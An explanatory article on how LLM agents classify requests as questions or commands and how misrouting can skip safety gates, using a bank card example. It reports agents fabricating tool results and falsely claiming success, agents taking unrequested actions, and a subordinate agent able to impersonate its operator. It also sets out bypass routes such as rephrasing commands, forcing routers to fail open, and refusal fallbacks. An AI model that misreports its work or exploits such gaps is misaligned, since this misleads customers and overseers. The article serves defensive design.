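# Intent Classification and Enforcement in LLM Agents: Can a Misrouted Request Bypass Safety Gates?

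## How an agent chooses between answering and acting

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model can operate other software as well as write text. It may look up a record, change a booking or transfer money. Many agents first sort each request, sending apparent questions to a part of the system that writes replies and apparent instructions to a part that can act. A statistical model usually does the sorting, and it makes mistakes. Designers also place safety checks between the model and the outside world, but in some systems those checks run only on certain paths, so a request sent down the wrong path might miss them.

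Banking shows the problem clearly because customers use nearly the same words to ask about an operation and to order it. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes Ryt AI, a licensed Malaysian bank's assistant, which turns typed sentences into real transfers and serves more than 50,000 users. The Paypers' *Backbase rolls out Conversational Banking* reports that more than ten banks already run agents from the software firm Backbase, whose example uses include blocking and replacing a lost card.

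A bank assistant might be able to both explain how to cancel a card and cancel it. "How do I cancel my card?" is a question and "Cancel my card" is a command, but "Can you cancel my card?" could be either.

### One request, from message to effect

Suppose the customer types "Cancel my card". After any screening for abusive input, the message reaches an intent classifier, which labels the request and so determines the path it takes. In the pattern that AWS's *Workflow for routing* describes, an LLM interprets the intent or category of a query, and the system passes the query to a specialised task or agent. Ryt AI's classifier has six labels, covering payments, transaction history, account details, spending insights, general questions about the bank, and casual chat. It can also ask the customer to clarify when the intent is unclear. *POLAR* (2026), a safety system for agents that call tools,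 has a router with only three labels, which are closer to the distinction between answering and acting. They separate requests that text alone can satisfy, requests that need the system to read data, and requests that change something.

Questions should go to the answer path, which is meant to return text. In Ryt AI, this path searches bank documents for relevant passages, and the model writes a reply from them. The customer-support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) can also fetch a customer's own records and current offers, but none of its tools performs a servicing action, and requests that need one go to a human operator. A command sent to such a path by mistake may get a useless reply, but it cannot cause a cancellation because the path has no tool that cancels anything.

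"Cancel my card" belongs on the action path, where the agent can call tools that change something outside the conversation. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a named function with given arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes five steps. The application sends the model the customer's request and a list of available tools; the model returns a tool call; the application runs the matching code; it sends the result back to the model; and the model writes a reply or makes further calls. For the card, the model might output the function name "cancel_card" and the card's identifier. The card still works until the application runs the function, so a validation gate can check the proposed call and stop it before it runs. Ryt AI, for example, checks a proposed transfer against the customer's balance and transaction limits, screens it for money laundering,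 and requires the customer to approve a summary before the money moves.

The last component is the output filter, which checks generated text before delivery. It cannot undo actions, so if the reply reads "I have cancelled your card", the filter can withhold the reply, but the agent has already cancelled the card.

Some agents have no separate classifier. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code sets the path in advance, from agents in a narrower sense, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. By default, OpenAI's interface also lets the model decide whether to call a tool, though a developer can force or forbid a call. The model then chooses between answering and acting as part of its output, and it can choose wrongly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that agents tend to call tools indiscriminately,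 even when they could answer directly. Their method for suppressing needless calls removed 38% of tool calls and reduced accuracy by 1.7%, so many of those calls were unnecessary.

### Four outcomes

"Cancel my card" is easy to tell from "How do I cancel my card?", but "Can you cancel my card?" could be a request or a question. This kind of ambiguity is an old problem in linguistics. *A Unified Theory of Language* (2025) illustrates it with "Can you pole vault?", which is an enquiry, and "Can you pass the salt?", which is a request. Listeners tell the two apart using their knowledge of the world, such as whether the action is feasible and whether it would benefit the speaker. By that test, a customer who sends "Can you cancel my card?" to a bank probably wants the card cancelled, but someone packing for a trip might only want to know whether the assistant could do it in an emergency.

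People can be far less direct than this. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) gives a scale of directness from "Open the window" to "The air feels stuffy", which names no action. A banking equivalent might be "I think I left my card in a taxi". People can disagree about even a plain imperative. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), an LLM classified "remind me about my schedule for the afternoon" as a calendar query. The paper counts this as an error because it treats the request as an instruction to set a reminder, but many people would read it as the model did.

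Two kinds of request and two paths give four outcomes.

| Outcome | In the bank | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | "How do I cancel my card?" brings instructions | The instructions are false or out of date |
| Command executed | "Cancel my card" cancels the card | Policy forbids the action, or the call names the wrong card |
| Command answered | "Cancel my card" brings only text | The card stays live, perhaps while the customer believes otherwise |
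| Question executed | "How do I cancel my card?" cancels the card | The customer loses a working card without having asked |

Correct routing does not by itself prevent false answers. Chua and colleagues report that the model made false statements in fewer than 1.5% of cases in Ryt AI's production logs. Most of these came from the agent that answers general questions, in response to questions that had been correctly routed to it.

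A customer whose command is misrouted can try again if the reply only gives instructions. The error is more harmful if the reply reports an action that never happened. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a classification of user-reported failures, counts 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented the actions it had performed. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a "Pay" button, reported a confirmation message that was not in the tool output, and then created real calendar events for a booking it had never seen confirmed. These agents had tools, so the cases do not measure how often a router is to blame, but they show that an agent can report success when the action did not happen. A customer with a stolen card who reads such a report will stop trying to cancel the card, and no safety gate will have failed, because no tool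 call reached one.

### Prohibited actions and unrequested ones

A question executed as a command raises a different difficulty, because the resulting action may be entirely within the rules.

A prohibited action is one that the operator's policy forbids in the current state. For example, *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with emotional users, includes a bank policy that lets the agent freeze and unfreeze cards. The agent must first authenticate the customer, and it must deny any request that concerns another client. The policy therefore always forbids freezing another client's card, but it forbids freezing the customer's own card only until authentication succeeds. The agent cannot tell from the wording of the request which case applies. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two records from financial customer service that have the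 same request, conversation history and object but differ in a single permission value. The correct outcome is to send one request on for execution and reject the other.

A permitted but unrequested action is one that policy allows but the user did not ask for. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's stated goals. These included making an unrequested phone call to an airport and reading the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. Both look helpful, which is partly why such actions are hard to catch.

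An authenticated customer might ask "How do I cancel my card?" and have the message misrouted to the action path. The model then proposes a cancellation. The gate checks whether the customer is known, whether the card is theirs and whether policy allows the function. All three checks pass, so the call runs. The gate works as designed, but it has no independent information about what the customer wants. Checking the system's interpretation of the message would not help, because that interpretation is wrong.

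A confirmation step can help because it lets a person decide whether the agent should act. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its software for building agents, recommends a pause for approval before side effects such as cancellations. It matters who gives the approval, because a bank employee who sees a well-formed request to cancel a card has little reason to refuse it, while a customer who never asked for the cancellation does. Even then, the customer has to read the prompt before tapping "Approve".

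### Why designers route requests at all

Sorting can be useful despite these errors. Anthropic argues that prompts suited to one kind of input can hurt performance on another, so specialised paths do better. A router can also send easy questions to a smaller, cheaper model.

The number of tools shown to the model also matters. Tool definitions take up space in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and OpenAI bills them as input. OpenAI's guide suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, but large organisations have many more. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a PayPal deployment in which the definitions of all the tools came to 140,200 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. That was 70.1% of a 200,000-token context before any customer input.

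Loading many tools also slows an agent down. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds per request with 120 tools loaded and more than 200 seconds with 180. As tool definitions filled more of the context, the rate at which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. So an overloaded agent can answer a command instead of acting on it even when there is no router. A router that trims the tool list may prevent some of these errors, though a bank assistant with a dozen functions would gain much less from it. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes a system with such a router. An LLM sorts each query about company records into one of five categories, and the main agent then receives a restricted set of tools matched to that category.

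These reasons concern performance and cost. A component that engineers added to save tokens can end up determining which safety checks apply to a request, and it was probably never tested for that.

### A label is not a permission

Labelling a request to guide how it is handled is different from authorising an action, even when one line of code does both. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) separates the two by distinguishing three kinds of intent. Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it. Inferred intent is the classifier's interpretation of that request. Authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that the system's policies and permissions allow. For example, a classifier may correctly infer that a customer wants a card cancelled, but the system may authorise nothing because the customer has not logged in.

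*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that separates intent classification from enforcement. The intent label selects handling instructions, for instance when a message suggests a risk of self-harm, but the output check examines every generated response regardless of the label. In a test with 200 harmful prompts, the share of harmful requests the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0% when it still computed and recorded its rejections but continued processing anyway. The prompts sought harmful text, not tool calls, but rejecting a tool call such as a cancellation would likewise only label it unless the rejection stopped the call.

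In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the security organisation OWASP advises developers to put authorisation in the downstream systems that carry out an operation, instead of relying on an LLM to decide what it may do. It also invokes complete mediation, the security principle that a system checks every access. For an agent, this means that every tool call must pass through a shared gate, whichever path produced it. *KAIJU* (2026), a design for running agents, has a gate that applies the same checks before every tool execution, whether the call came from the original plan, a later revision or a monitoring component.

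Many systems instead have checks that depend on the route. OpenAI warns that the guardrails in its agent software "don't run everywhere". Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final reply, and tool guardrails only for the functions to which a developer has attached them. If the bank's engineers put the ownership check in the card agent but let the general-questions agent call the same cancellation function, a misrouted request could cancel a card without the check running. OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

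A misrouted request can bypass a safety gate only if some path can cause effects without passing through it. A gate shared by every path blocks prohibited actions however a request is routed, to the extent that its checks are sound, but it still allows permitted actions that nobody requested.

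## How intent classifiers route requests and how often they err

How often a request takes the wrong path depends on how the classifier assigns a label and what the system does when the classifier's confidence is low. The consequences of a wrong label depend on what the label controls. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2026) describes a simple kind of chatbot in which a trained model matches each message to an intent, and the chatbot then runs any action a developer has linked to that intent, such as creating a calendar event. In such a chatbot, a wrong label alone can cause a wrong action. In most LLM agents, the label only selects a path, and the model must still propose a tool call.

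### What the labels separate

*Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), which prepares training data for a banking app's customer service, divides customers' requests into "Information Request" and "Action Request". Action requests include complaints and error reports, because a customer who reports a fault is implicitly asking the bank to fix it. "The transfer screen keeps freezing" would therefore count as an action request, although the assistant may have no tool to help.

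*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) includes a workplace assistant prompt whose "TRANSACTIONAL" class covers getting things as well as creating, updating, deleting and cancelling them. A request to look up a record can therefore get the same label as a request to delete it. A system that used this label to decide which requests need a safety check would have to check both or neither.

The three-label router in *POLAR* keeps reading apart from changing. Its prompt gives an LLM these choices:

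| Label | Meaning | In the bank |
|---|---|---|
| JustAnswer | Text is enough | "How do I cancel my card?" |
| ReadOnly | The system must look something up but change nothing | "Is my card still active?" |
| Mutating | The system must change something | "Cancel my card" |

Only requests with the third label reach POLAR's safety gate, which estimates whether an action can be undone. If the router labelled "Cancel my card" as ReadOnly and the agent could still call the cancellation tool, the call would bypass the gate.

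The researchers did not run this router in their evaluation, so its error rate is unknown. The version of the system they tested identified read-only tools from the tools' own metadata. It ran the gate whenever the agent proposed a call to any other tool, so a misread message could not switch the gate off.

### Four ways to choose a label

The simplest intent classifier gives each message the label of the most similar example. *KumbhDoot* (Sakalkar, Singh and Raskar, 2026) describes an assistant for pilgrims at the Kumbh Mela, a religious gathering in India. Its router holds about 520 example messages in English, Hindi and Marathi, each labelled with one of 26 intents, or about 20 examples per intent. An encoder model turns each example into a vector (a list of numbers) once at start-up, and does the same for each new message as it arrives. Messages with similar meanings get vectors that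 point in similar directions.

For a message *q* with vector φ(*q*), and examples with vectors *e*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ, the router computes:

*i*\* = argmaxᵢ φ(*q*) · *e*ᵢ

label = *y*ᵢ\*

*s* = φ(*q*) · *e*ᵢ\*

Every vector has length one, so the dot product φ(*q*) · *e*ᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. The router finds the example with the highest product, assigns its label to the request, and keeps the product *s* as a confidence score.

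This is fast and easy to audit, because an engineer can see which example produced a label. But *s* measures only how close the best match is, so it can be high even when the next match is almost as close. Suppose "Can you cancel my card?" scores 0.93 against the command "Cancel my card" and 0.92 against the question "How do I cancel my card?". The router would label it a command with a score of 0.93. Sakalkar and colleagues acknowledge that, near the boundary between intents, the closest record may not be the intended one. They have not yet measured the router's accuracy.

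KumbhDoot also checks messages against a list of emergency phrases before it looks for an intent. In the published algorithm, however, an earlier step searches for a stored answer to a similar question and returns it if the match is close enough. The emergency check never runs on messages answered this way, so it is a route-dependent check. The paper calls the emergency path its most serious limitation for a different reason, which is that keywords can miss indirect phrasing.

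A second design is to put labelled examples in an LLM's prompt and have the LLM choose the label. One example in the workplace-assistant prompt labels "Can you make a revision to my dependents?" as transactional, which shows the model that a command can be phrased as a question. A system could also retrieve the examples nearest to each new message, as KumbhDoot does, and pass several of them to the LLM instead of copying one label. The model could then compare "Cancel my card" with "How do I cancel my card?" before choosing. Retrieval might return only commands, though, and so bias the model towards acting.

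A single LLM call can also classify requests using only definitions, with no examples, as POLAR's prompt does, but this is slow. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) reports that a remote call to GPT-4o-mini took about 0.67 seconds per message, while a small text classifier took less than 4 milliseconds.

The fourth design makes the routing decision in two stages. *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends requests to specialised agents for tasks such as flight booking and food delivery. The first stage chooses whether to call one agent, plan a sequence of several, answer directly, or escalate, which means rejecting or deferring the request for reasons such as safety or missing authorisation. The second stage runs only if the first chooses to call an agent or plan a sequence, and it selects the agents and fills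 in the arguments.

Each stage gives a confidence score, and AgentGate uses the lower of the two. If that score falls below a threshold, a stronger remote model repeats both stages. The published algorithm then accepts the remote model's decision even if that model's confidence is also low, so low confidence alone never stops a request.

AgentGate adds fixed rules for cases the model handles badly. One rule escalates any request with sensitive or unauthorised content. When the first stage fails, for instance because its output is malformed, another rule makes the router call a candidate agent if any is available. The router therefore fails open, letting the request through when the classifier fails. Some of these agents only report the weather, and a later gate might still stop a harmful call, but asking the user would be safer for agents that spend money.

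### Thresholds and abstention

A router can abstain when its confidence is low. The enterprise assistant in *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) uses a small classifier with a default confidence threshold of 0.85, which operators can change. A message that scores above the threshold proceeds with its label. If the score is below the threshold, the system either asks the user to rephrase or rewrites the message automatically and tries again. Asking is safer when the system can take actions, because an automatic rewrite could turn a question into a command.

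Suppose a bank's classifier labels 1,000 messages as questions or commands and gets 949 right. The bank asks the customer to clarify whenever the score falls below a threshold. These invented figures show the effect of three settings:

| Threshold | Customers asked to clarify | Asked needlessly | Commands sent to the answer path | Questions sent to the action path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 50 | 30 | 21 | 10 |
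| 0.85 | 150 | 115 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 256 | 5 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 prevents 10 missed commands but causes 85 more needless clarifications. Raising it to 0.95 prevents only 6 more missed commands and causes another 141 needless clarifications. Seven errors remain at 0.95 because the classifier was confident and wrong. The bank could also use two thresholds, requiring more confidence to send a message to the action path than to the answer path.

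Thresholds also help with out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the labels but get one anyway if the classifier must always choose. Šléher and colleagues tested this with routers for law, finance and health. They added messages that the routers should reject, taken from seven other datasets. Five of the datasets contained mostly abusive language, two of them in Danish and Slovak, and the other two contained ordinary questions on other subjects.

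| Router | Messages within the three subjects routed correctly | Out-of-scope messages rejected (average of seven datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, single call | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, single call | 95.7% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, single call | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Similarity to examples (best version) | 90.0% | 42.5% |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.75 | 93.7% | 73.3% |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% |
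| ModernBERT, threshold 0.99 | 99.9% | 19.7% |

A threshold chosen for one classifier may be useless for another. With WideMLP, a small network that classifies a message by the words it contains, a higher threshold rejects more out-of-scope messages but also more legitimate ones, as in the invented bank example. Llama 3.2 3B rejected almost everything, including most of the messages it should have accepted. ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained for the task, accepted about 80% of out-of-scope messages even with a threshold of 0.99, so its high scores did not mean that it was likely to be right.

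The routers that compared messages with examples, a method close to KumbhDoot's, routed legitimate messages well but rejected fewer than half of the others. The two best LLMs rejected over 90% of the abusive messages but only about 46% of 128 questions about machine learning. A bank is likely to receive polite requests that resemble its own work, such as "Cancel my gym membership", and results on abusive messages poorly predict how a router would handle them. The LLMs in this test are small and now old, so current models may do better.

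### A router that passed its own tests

*UAE GovTrust Scope Filtering Gains and Routing Failures* (Mihajlovic, 2026) tested a rule-based router for questions about public services in the United Arab Emirates. For each question, the router decides whether to answer, ask for clarification or abstain. If it answers, it also chooses the scope of the search, meaning the territory or authority whose services the system searches. This can be difficult because a question may name several places. For example, someone with a car registered in Dubai who asks about a toll gate in Abu Dhabi needs the Abu Dhabi service.

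Mihajlovic developed the rules and the original questions together. On those questions, in English and Arabic, the router chose the right action 100 times out of 100. It also chose the right scope for all 72 questions that had an answer in the catalogue.

Mihajlovic then took 24 of the questions and changed each in seven ways, for example by paraphrasing it, adding an irrelevant fact or correcting an earlier statement. The router chose both the right action and the right scope for 2 of the 168 resulting questions. It wrongly asked for clarification or abstained on 120, and answered 46 with the wrong scope. For example, any mention of the emirate of Sharjah made the router abstain, even if the user had only lived there in the past. The year someone bought a phone could make it treat a current question as one about old rules.

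Mihajlovic wrote these changes to target weaknesses that an audit had already found in the router, so the result of 2 in 168 does not estimate how often the router would fail in ordinary use. It does show that the router could score perfectly on the original questions despite these weaknesses.

The router's mistakes were also permanent, because it acts as a hard filter and the search covers only the entries it lets through. If *G* is the set of relevant entries and *C* is the set that survives the filter, any later step can find at most |*G* ∩ *C*| / |*G*| of the relevant entries. That share is zero if the filter removes the only relevant entry. One search method put a relevant entry first for 76 of the 168 questions without the router and for only 1 with it, because the router chose the wrong filter. When Mihajlovic supplied the correct action and scope by hand, filtering raised the same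 method's successes to 161.

### Why average accuracy says little about safety

A confusion table lists what users meant in its rows and what the classifier chose in its columns. Accuracy is the share of messages in the cells where the two agree, so it doesn't show which kinds of errors the classifier makes. Two bank classifiers that each mislabel 50 messages in 1,000 would both be 95% accurate. One might send 50 commands to the answer path, so 50 customers have to ask again, while the other sends 50 questions to the action path, where each might lead to a cancelled card.

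Cheng and colleagues tested the AgentGate router with several language models on 400 requests. Phi-3.5-mini chose the right action most often, in 96.3% of cases, but escalated only 80% of the requests that needed to be stopped or deferred. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right action in 94.3% of cases and escalated all of those requests. Choosing the model with the best overall accuracy would therefore have meant missing a fifth of the requests that needed escalation. A simpler router built only from rules chose the right action in 74% of cases and escalated none of the requests it should have.

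A classifier's average accuracy can also be much higher than its accuracy on the requests that need special handling. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering over hospital records, reports that a keyword classifier correctly identified the intent of 68% of questions. It scored 100% on questions that needed no special handling and 20% on those that did. These figures imply that about 60% of the questions needed no special handling, so those questions account for most of the 68%.

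Classifiers also tend to make more errors where different intents share vocabulary. In *Semantic Routing Framework for Multi-Domain Telecom Intent-Based Networking* (2026), the trained routers handled four of five categories accurately but had difficulty with the fifth, network analytics and reporting, where verbs such as "show", "get" and "generate" overlap. Confusing two kinds of report may do little harm, but in a bank the shared verb could be "cancel", which appears both in questions about cancelling and in commands to cancel. SAFESHIELD's classifier achieved 82.7% accuracy on 77 banking intents, but that figure does not measure how often it confused a question with a command.

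### Questions mistaken for commands

Few studies count this confusion separately. *MindTrellis* (2026) comes close to doing so. It describes a tool for building a map of linked ideas with an AI system. GPT-4o sorted users' messages into requests for information, requests to expand on an existing idea, and contributions that modify the map. Two researchers checked all 152 messages from a user study and found 9 confusions between the first two categories and 4 between contributions and either of the other two.

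On these figures, the classifier confused reading and modifying in 2.6% of messages, and its total error rate was 8.6%. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the line between reading and modifying is not entirely clear, because expanding on an idea can also add to the map.

In agents without a separate classifier, the same confusion can occur inside the model. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built 500 pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. The model Qwen3-8B began a tool call when the verb was one like "write" and a text reply when it was one like "discuss". The experiment shows that a single word can determine whether the model calls a tool, but it does not measure how often models choose wrongly, because the researchers kept only pairs in which the verb changed the response.

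More worryingly, Gong and colleagues found that when a request contained neither kind of verb, the model's average probability of starting a tool call was 0.85, compared with 0.004 for requests to discuss or analyse. The model acted by default unless the wording of the request suppressed it, mainly because of the part of the prompt that explains how to format a tool call. When the researchers left only that part in place, the probability approached 1 whichever verb they used. Instructions that look purely technical can therefore make a model more likely to treat an ambiguous message as a command.

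Wording can also cause the opposite error. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reworded tasks for email agents without changing the intended outcome. In one set of tasks, formal wording raised the share in which the agent called no tool from 0.4% to 12.2%, while the share with unwanted changes fell from 8.9% to 4.8%. In another, indirect wording reduced the share of successful conversations by 22.4 percentage points, from 52.7%, without a significant rise in incorrect actions. The agents mostly failed by doing too little. But the user wanted work done in all of these tests, so they don't measure how often a plain question triggers an action.

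Users' requests may also be getting harder to classify. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. Plain imperatives fell from 34.1% to 28.0% of requests, and requests in the form "Can you translate this?" fell from about 8% to 5%. Prompts that did not name the action rose the most, from 37.1% to 52.0% of requests for a task. People who share their chats may write differently from bank customers, but a classifier that relies on verbs would have little to work with in messages that don't name the action.

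Missing verbs are more common in follow-up messages, where the earlier conversation supplies the meaning. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which examines whether coding agents do more than users asked, requires its judge to read every earlier user message and work out what the user had authorised at the time of each action. The judge's instructions treat "how would you add the retry logic?" as a question, not a request. A question asked in the middle of a task leaves the earlier permission unchanged.

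POLAR's router prompt, by contrast, tells the model to read the user's most recent message. If the bank's assistant has just asked "Shall I cancel the card ending 4471?" and the customer replies "Yes, go ahead", that message doesn't specify the action or the card.

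## When an action request on the answer path escapes the gate

If the bank's classifier labels "Cancel my card" as a question, the message goes to the answer path and skips the gate that checks cancellations, which is on the action path. Whether that matters depends on what the answer path can do.

If the answer path has no tools and no credentials, the model can only write text. It might write a well-formed call to "cancel_card", but no code on that path would run it. No action escapes the gate, but the customer's request goes unmet.

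The tool must be unavailable to the answer path in the application as well as in the prompt. Leaving "cancel_card" off the model's tool list makes a call unlikely, but the model may still make one, for example because the name came up earlier in the conversation. If the code that runs tool calls accepts that name and has credentials for the card system, it will cancel the card. Withholding those credentials from the answer path prevents this whatever the model writes.

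*chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can only answer questions, which it does by searching more than 30,000 documents for physicists at CERN's ATLAS experiment. A single LLM call sorts each query into one of four intents: a physics question, a question about who holds a post, a dangerous request, or something unclear or out of scope. Only physics questions continue to the search. The others get a fixed response, which for a dangerous request is a refusal.

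If the routing call returns an error, the query still goes to the search so that the service stays available. A dangerous request can therefore get through without being refused. But the components behind the router only retrieve documents and write answers, so the worst result is a harmful or inaccurate reply.

### False reports of success

An unmet request does more harm if the reply claims the work is done. In one task from *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour in agents with tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another task, GLM 5.3 FlashX ran into login and interface errors while trying to return an Amazon order, then invented tool outputs and return numbers and claimed success.

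The closest evidence on misrouted commands comes from *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), which counted fabricated tool use in 13 models. Among runs that ended with a wrong result, the fabrication rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

The harness, the program that reads a model's output and runs its tool calls, was part of the cause. The researchers examined 469 wrong runs in which a commercial model had made no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. The harness prioritized the final answer and ended the run before executing the action. The answer then stated the result the model had expected.

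A command on the answer path meets similar conditions. The model can predict what a successful cancellation would look like, and there is no tool result to contradict it. Across the 13 models, those that skipped tool calls more often also tended to fabricate more often, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The harness also affected whether models called tools. Qwen2.5-14B did so in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% through its native function-calling interface. Many of these models are now old, and the study didn't involve a router, so the rates don't predict how often a bank's answer path would make a false claim. The results do show that the software around a model can lead it to make false reports.

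AI companies now track the problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models score false completion claims, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as a misaligned behaviour. Standard tests of tool use can miss it because, as *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out, they give an invented result and an honest report of failure the same score when both leave the answer wrong.

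### Checking a claim against the log

A false completion claim is easier to check than most false statements, because the application can log every tool call it runs, with the arguments and the result. If a misrouted command leads to a reply that the card is cancelled, but the log contains no call to "cancel_card", the system withholds the reply.

Checking other claims requires a closer reading of the record. *HINTBench* (2026), a test of agent failures that occur without an attacker, defines a "state false report" as a claim of success after a tool returned failure, partial completion or an unknown outcome. The table adds cases from two other studies to the invented bank example.

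| What the agent reported | What the record contained | What the check must examine |
|---|---|---|
| "Your card is cancelled" (invented example) | No call to the cancellation function | Whether a call exists |
| The email went out (*HINTBench*) | The email tool returned a failure | The result |
| All five files uploaded (*HINTBench*) | Three uploads succeeded and two failed | The details of the result |
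| The staff handbook is attached (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*) | The call that sent the email had no attachment | The arguments |
| The Spotify task is complete (*AgentDecept*) | The agent made the additions but abandoned the removals | The user's original request |

The Spotify case is the hardest to detect because the additions the agent reported were real. To find the omission, a checker has to compare the report with what the user wanted. In the bank, that means interpreting the customer's message again, and the checker could repeat the classifier's mistake. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses LLMs to judge whether agents finished their tasks, and in one condition gives the judge a list of the expected actions. A bank has no such list for a live conversation.

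A false report can also follow a successful block. In another example from *HINTBench*, an agent using a read-only account tries to edit a title, gets a permission error, and tells the user that the title has changed. The benchmark labels the attempted edit and the false report separately, because fixing one would not fix the other.

The check must use the application's log, not another agent's account of events. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that Anthropic acknowledges its Opus 5 model can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. A bank could avoid much of the problem by having ordinary code, rather than a model, use the tool's result to write confirmations such as "Card ending 4471 cancelled at 14:02".

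A promise such as "I'll cancel that for you now" is harder to catch because it refers to the future, so an empty log does not contradict it. *Babysitting AI Agents* counts 204 user reports (3.1%) in which an agent misrepresented its tools or capabilities, and a promise like this from an answer path would belong in that group. The path's instructions could state that it cannot cancel cards and should direct the customer to a screen where they can do so.

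### When misrouting becomes a bypass

Misrouting is more serious if the answer path can take actions. Suppose a customer writes "Can you cancel the card ending 9020?", and the card belongs to someone else. The gate on the action path would block the request, but the classifier labels the message as a question.

For a route *r*, let *E*(*r*) be the set of actions that the route can execute. Let *G*(*r*, *a*) be 1 if the checks on that route allow action *a*, and 0 if they stop it. Sending the request down a wrong route *w* instead of the right route *r* bypasses the gate when three conditions hold:

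*a* ∈ *E*(*w*)

*G*(*r*, *a*) = 0

*G*(*w*, *a*) = 1

A misrouted request escapes the gate when the wrong route can execute the action, the right route would have stopped it, and the wrong route does not stop it. An answer path without tools fails the first condition. If both routes share a gate that reaches the same decision whatever label the classifier gave the request, *G*(*r*, *a*) and *G*(*w*, *a*) are equal, so the second and third conditions cannot both hold.

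Several designs can meet all three conditions. The simplest uses the label as permission, as in POLAR, where the router's label determines whether the safety gate runs. The customer's wording influences the label, so anyone who can write to the assistant has some control over whether the gate runs. An attacker could rephrase a command until the classifier labels it a question.

A second design gates only the action path, because the answer path isn't meant to act, but the answer path still has a tool that can write data. This can easily happen by accident. For example, an engineer might give the answer path a general card-service tool to look up a card's status, without noticing that the tool also accepts cancellations.

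The classifier can also fail open. This is acceptable in chATLAS because nothing behind its router takes actions. AgentGate's router also fails open, but the agents behind it may be able to spend money. An attacker might cause the failure deliberately, for instance by sending a message too long for the routing model. A validation gate that fails open creates a similar gap later in the pipeline.

A refusal can also lead to a bypass if the system treats it as an ordinary error and tries its second-choice agent. For example, the card agent's gate refuses to cancel card 9020, so the router passes the request to the general-questions agent, which can call the same cancellation function without an ownership check. Cao and colleagues ban such fallback routes in their design.

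### Labels that select a weaker check

In some systems every route has a check, but the checks differ in strictness. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a continuously running agent that one operator used over 23 days. It has gates for incoming messages, tool calls and replies. When the operator is typing, the reply gate applies only fixed rules, because the operator can judge the reply. When the work starts from a scheduled job or an email, the gate also uses an LLM to score the reply. Typed messages also skip some of the checks for injected instructions. The source of a message determines how strictly the system checks it, much as an intent label could.

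During the deployment, the agent found a fault that shows the danger of relying on such a distinction. One tool let subordinate agents ask the operator questions, but it inserted their text into the main program as if the operator had typed it. A subordinate agent could therefore impersonate the operator, and its text would have received the lighter checks under Springdrift's split. Brady replaced the tool with structured return values. The lighter checks do not apply to actions, because the gate on tool calls always runs the full LLM scorer.

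Springdrift also applies different thresholds to different agents, and a small difference can change the outcome. The system multiplies each concern's importance by its severity, adds the results, and divides the total by the highest possible score. In a worked example, an email containing internal links and technical details scores 64 out of 125, or 0.51. The email agent's threshold for rejection is 0.50, so the system blocks the email. Under the default threshold of 0.55, the same score would only have led to a request for changes. Springdrift reduces the risk by giving email tools only to the email agent and by limiting recipients to a fixed list that the scorer cannot override.

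Designers have a practical reason to relax some checks. Of 4,835 evaluations by Springdrift's gates, 37% ended in a rejection or a request for changes. Brady attributes the high rate to active development, including a period when the output gate ran its full evaluation on every reply. But the lighter checks for typed messages were a response to one false alarm, not to a systematic test of what those checks would miss.

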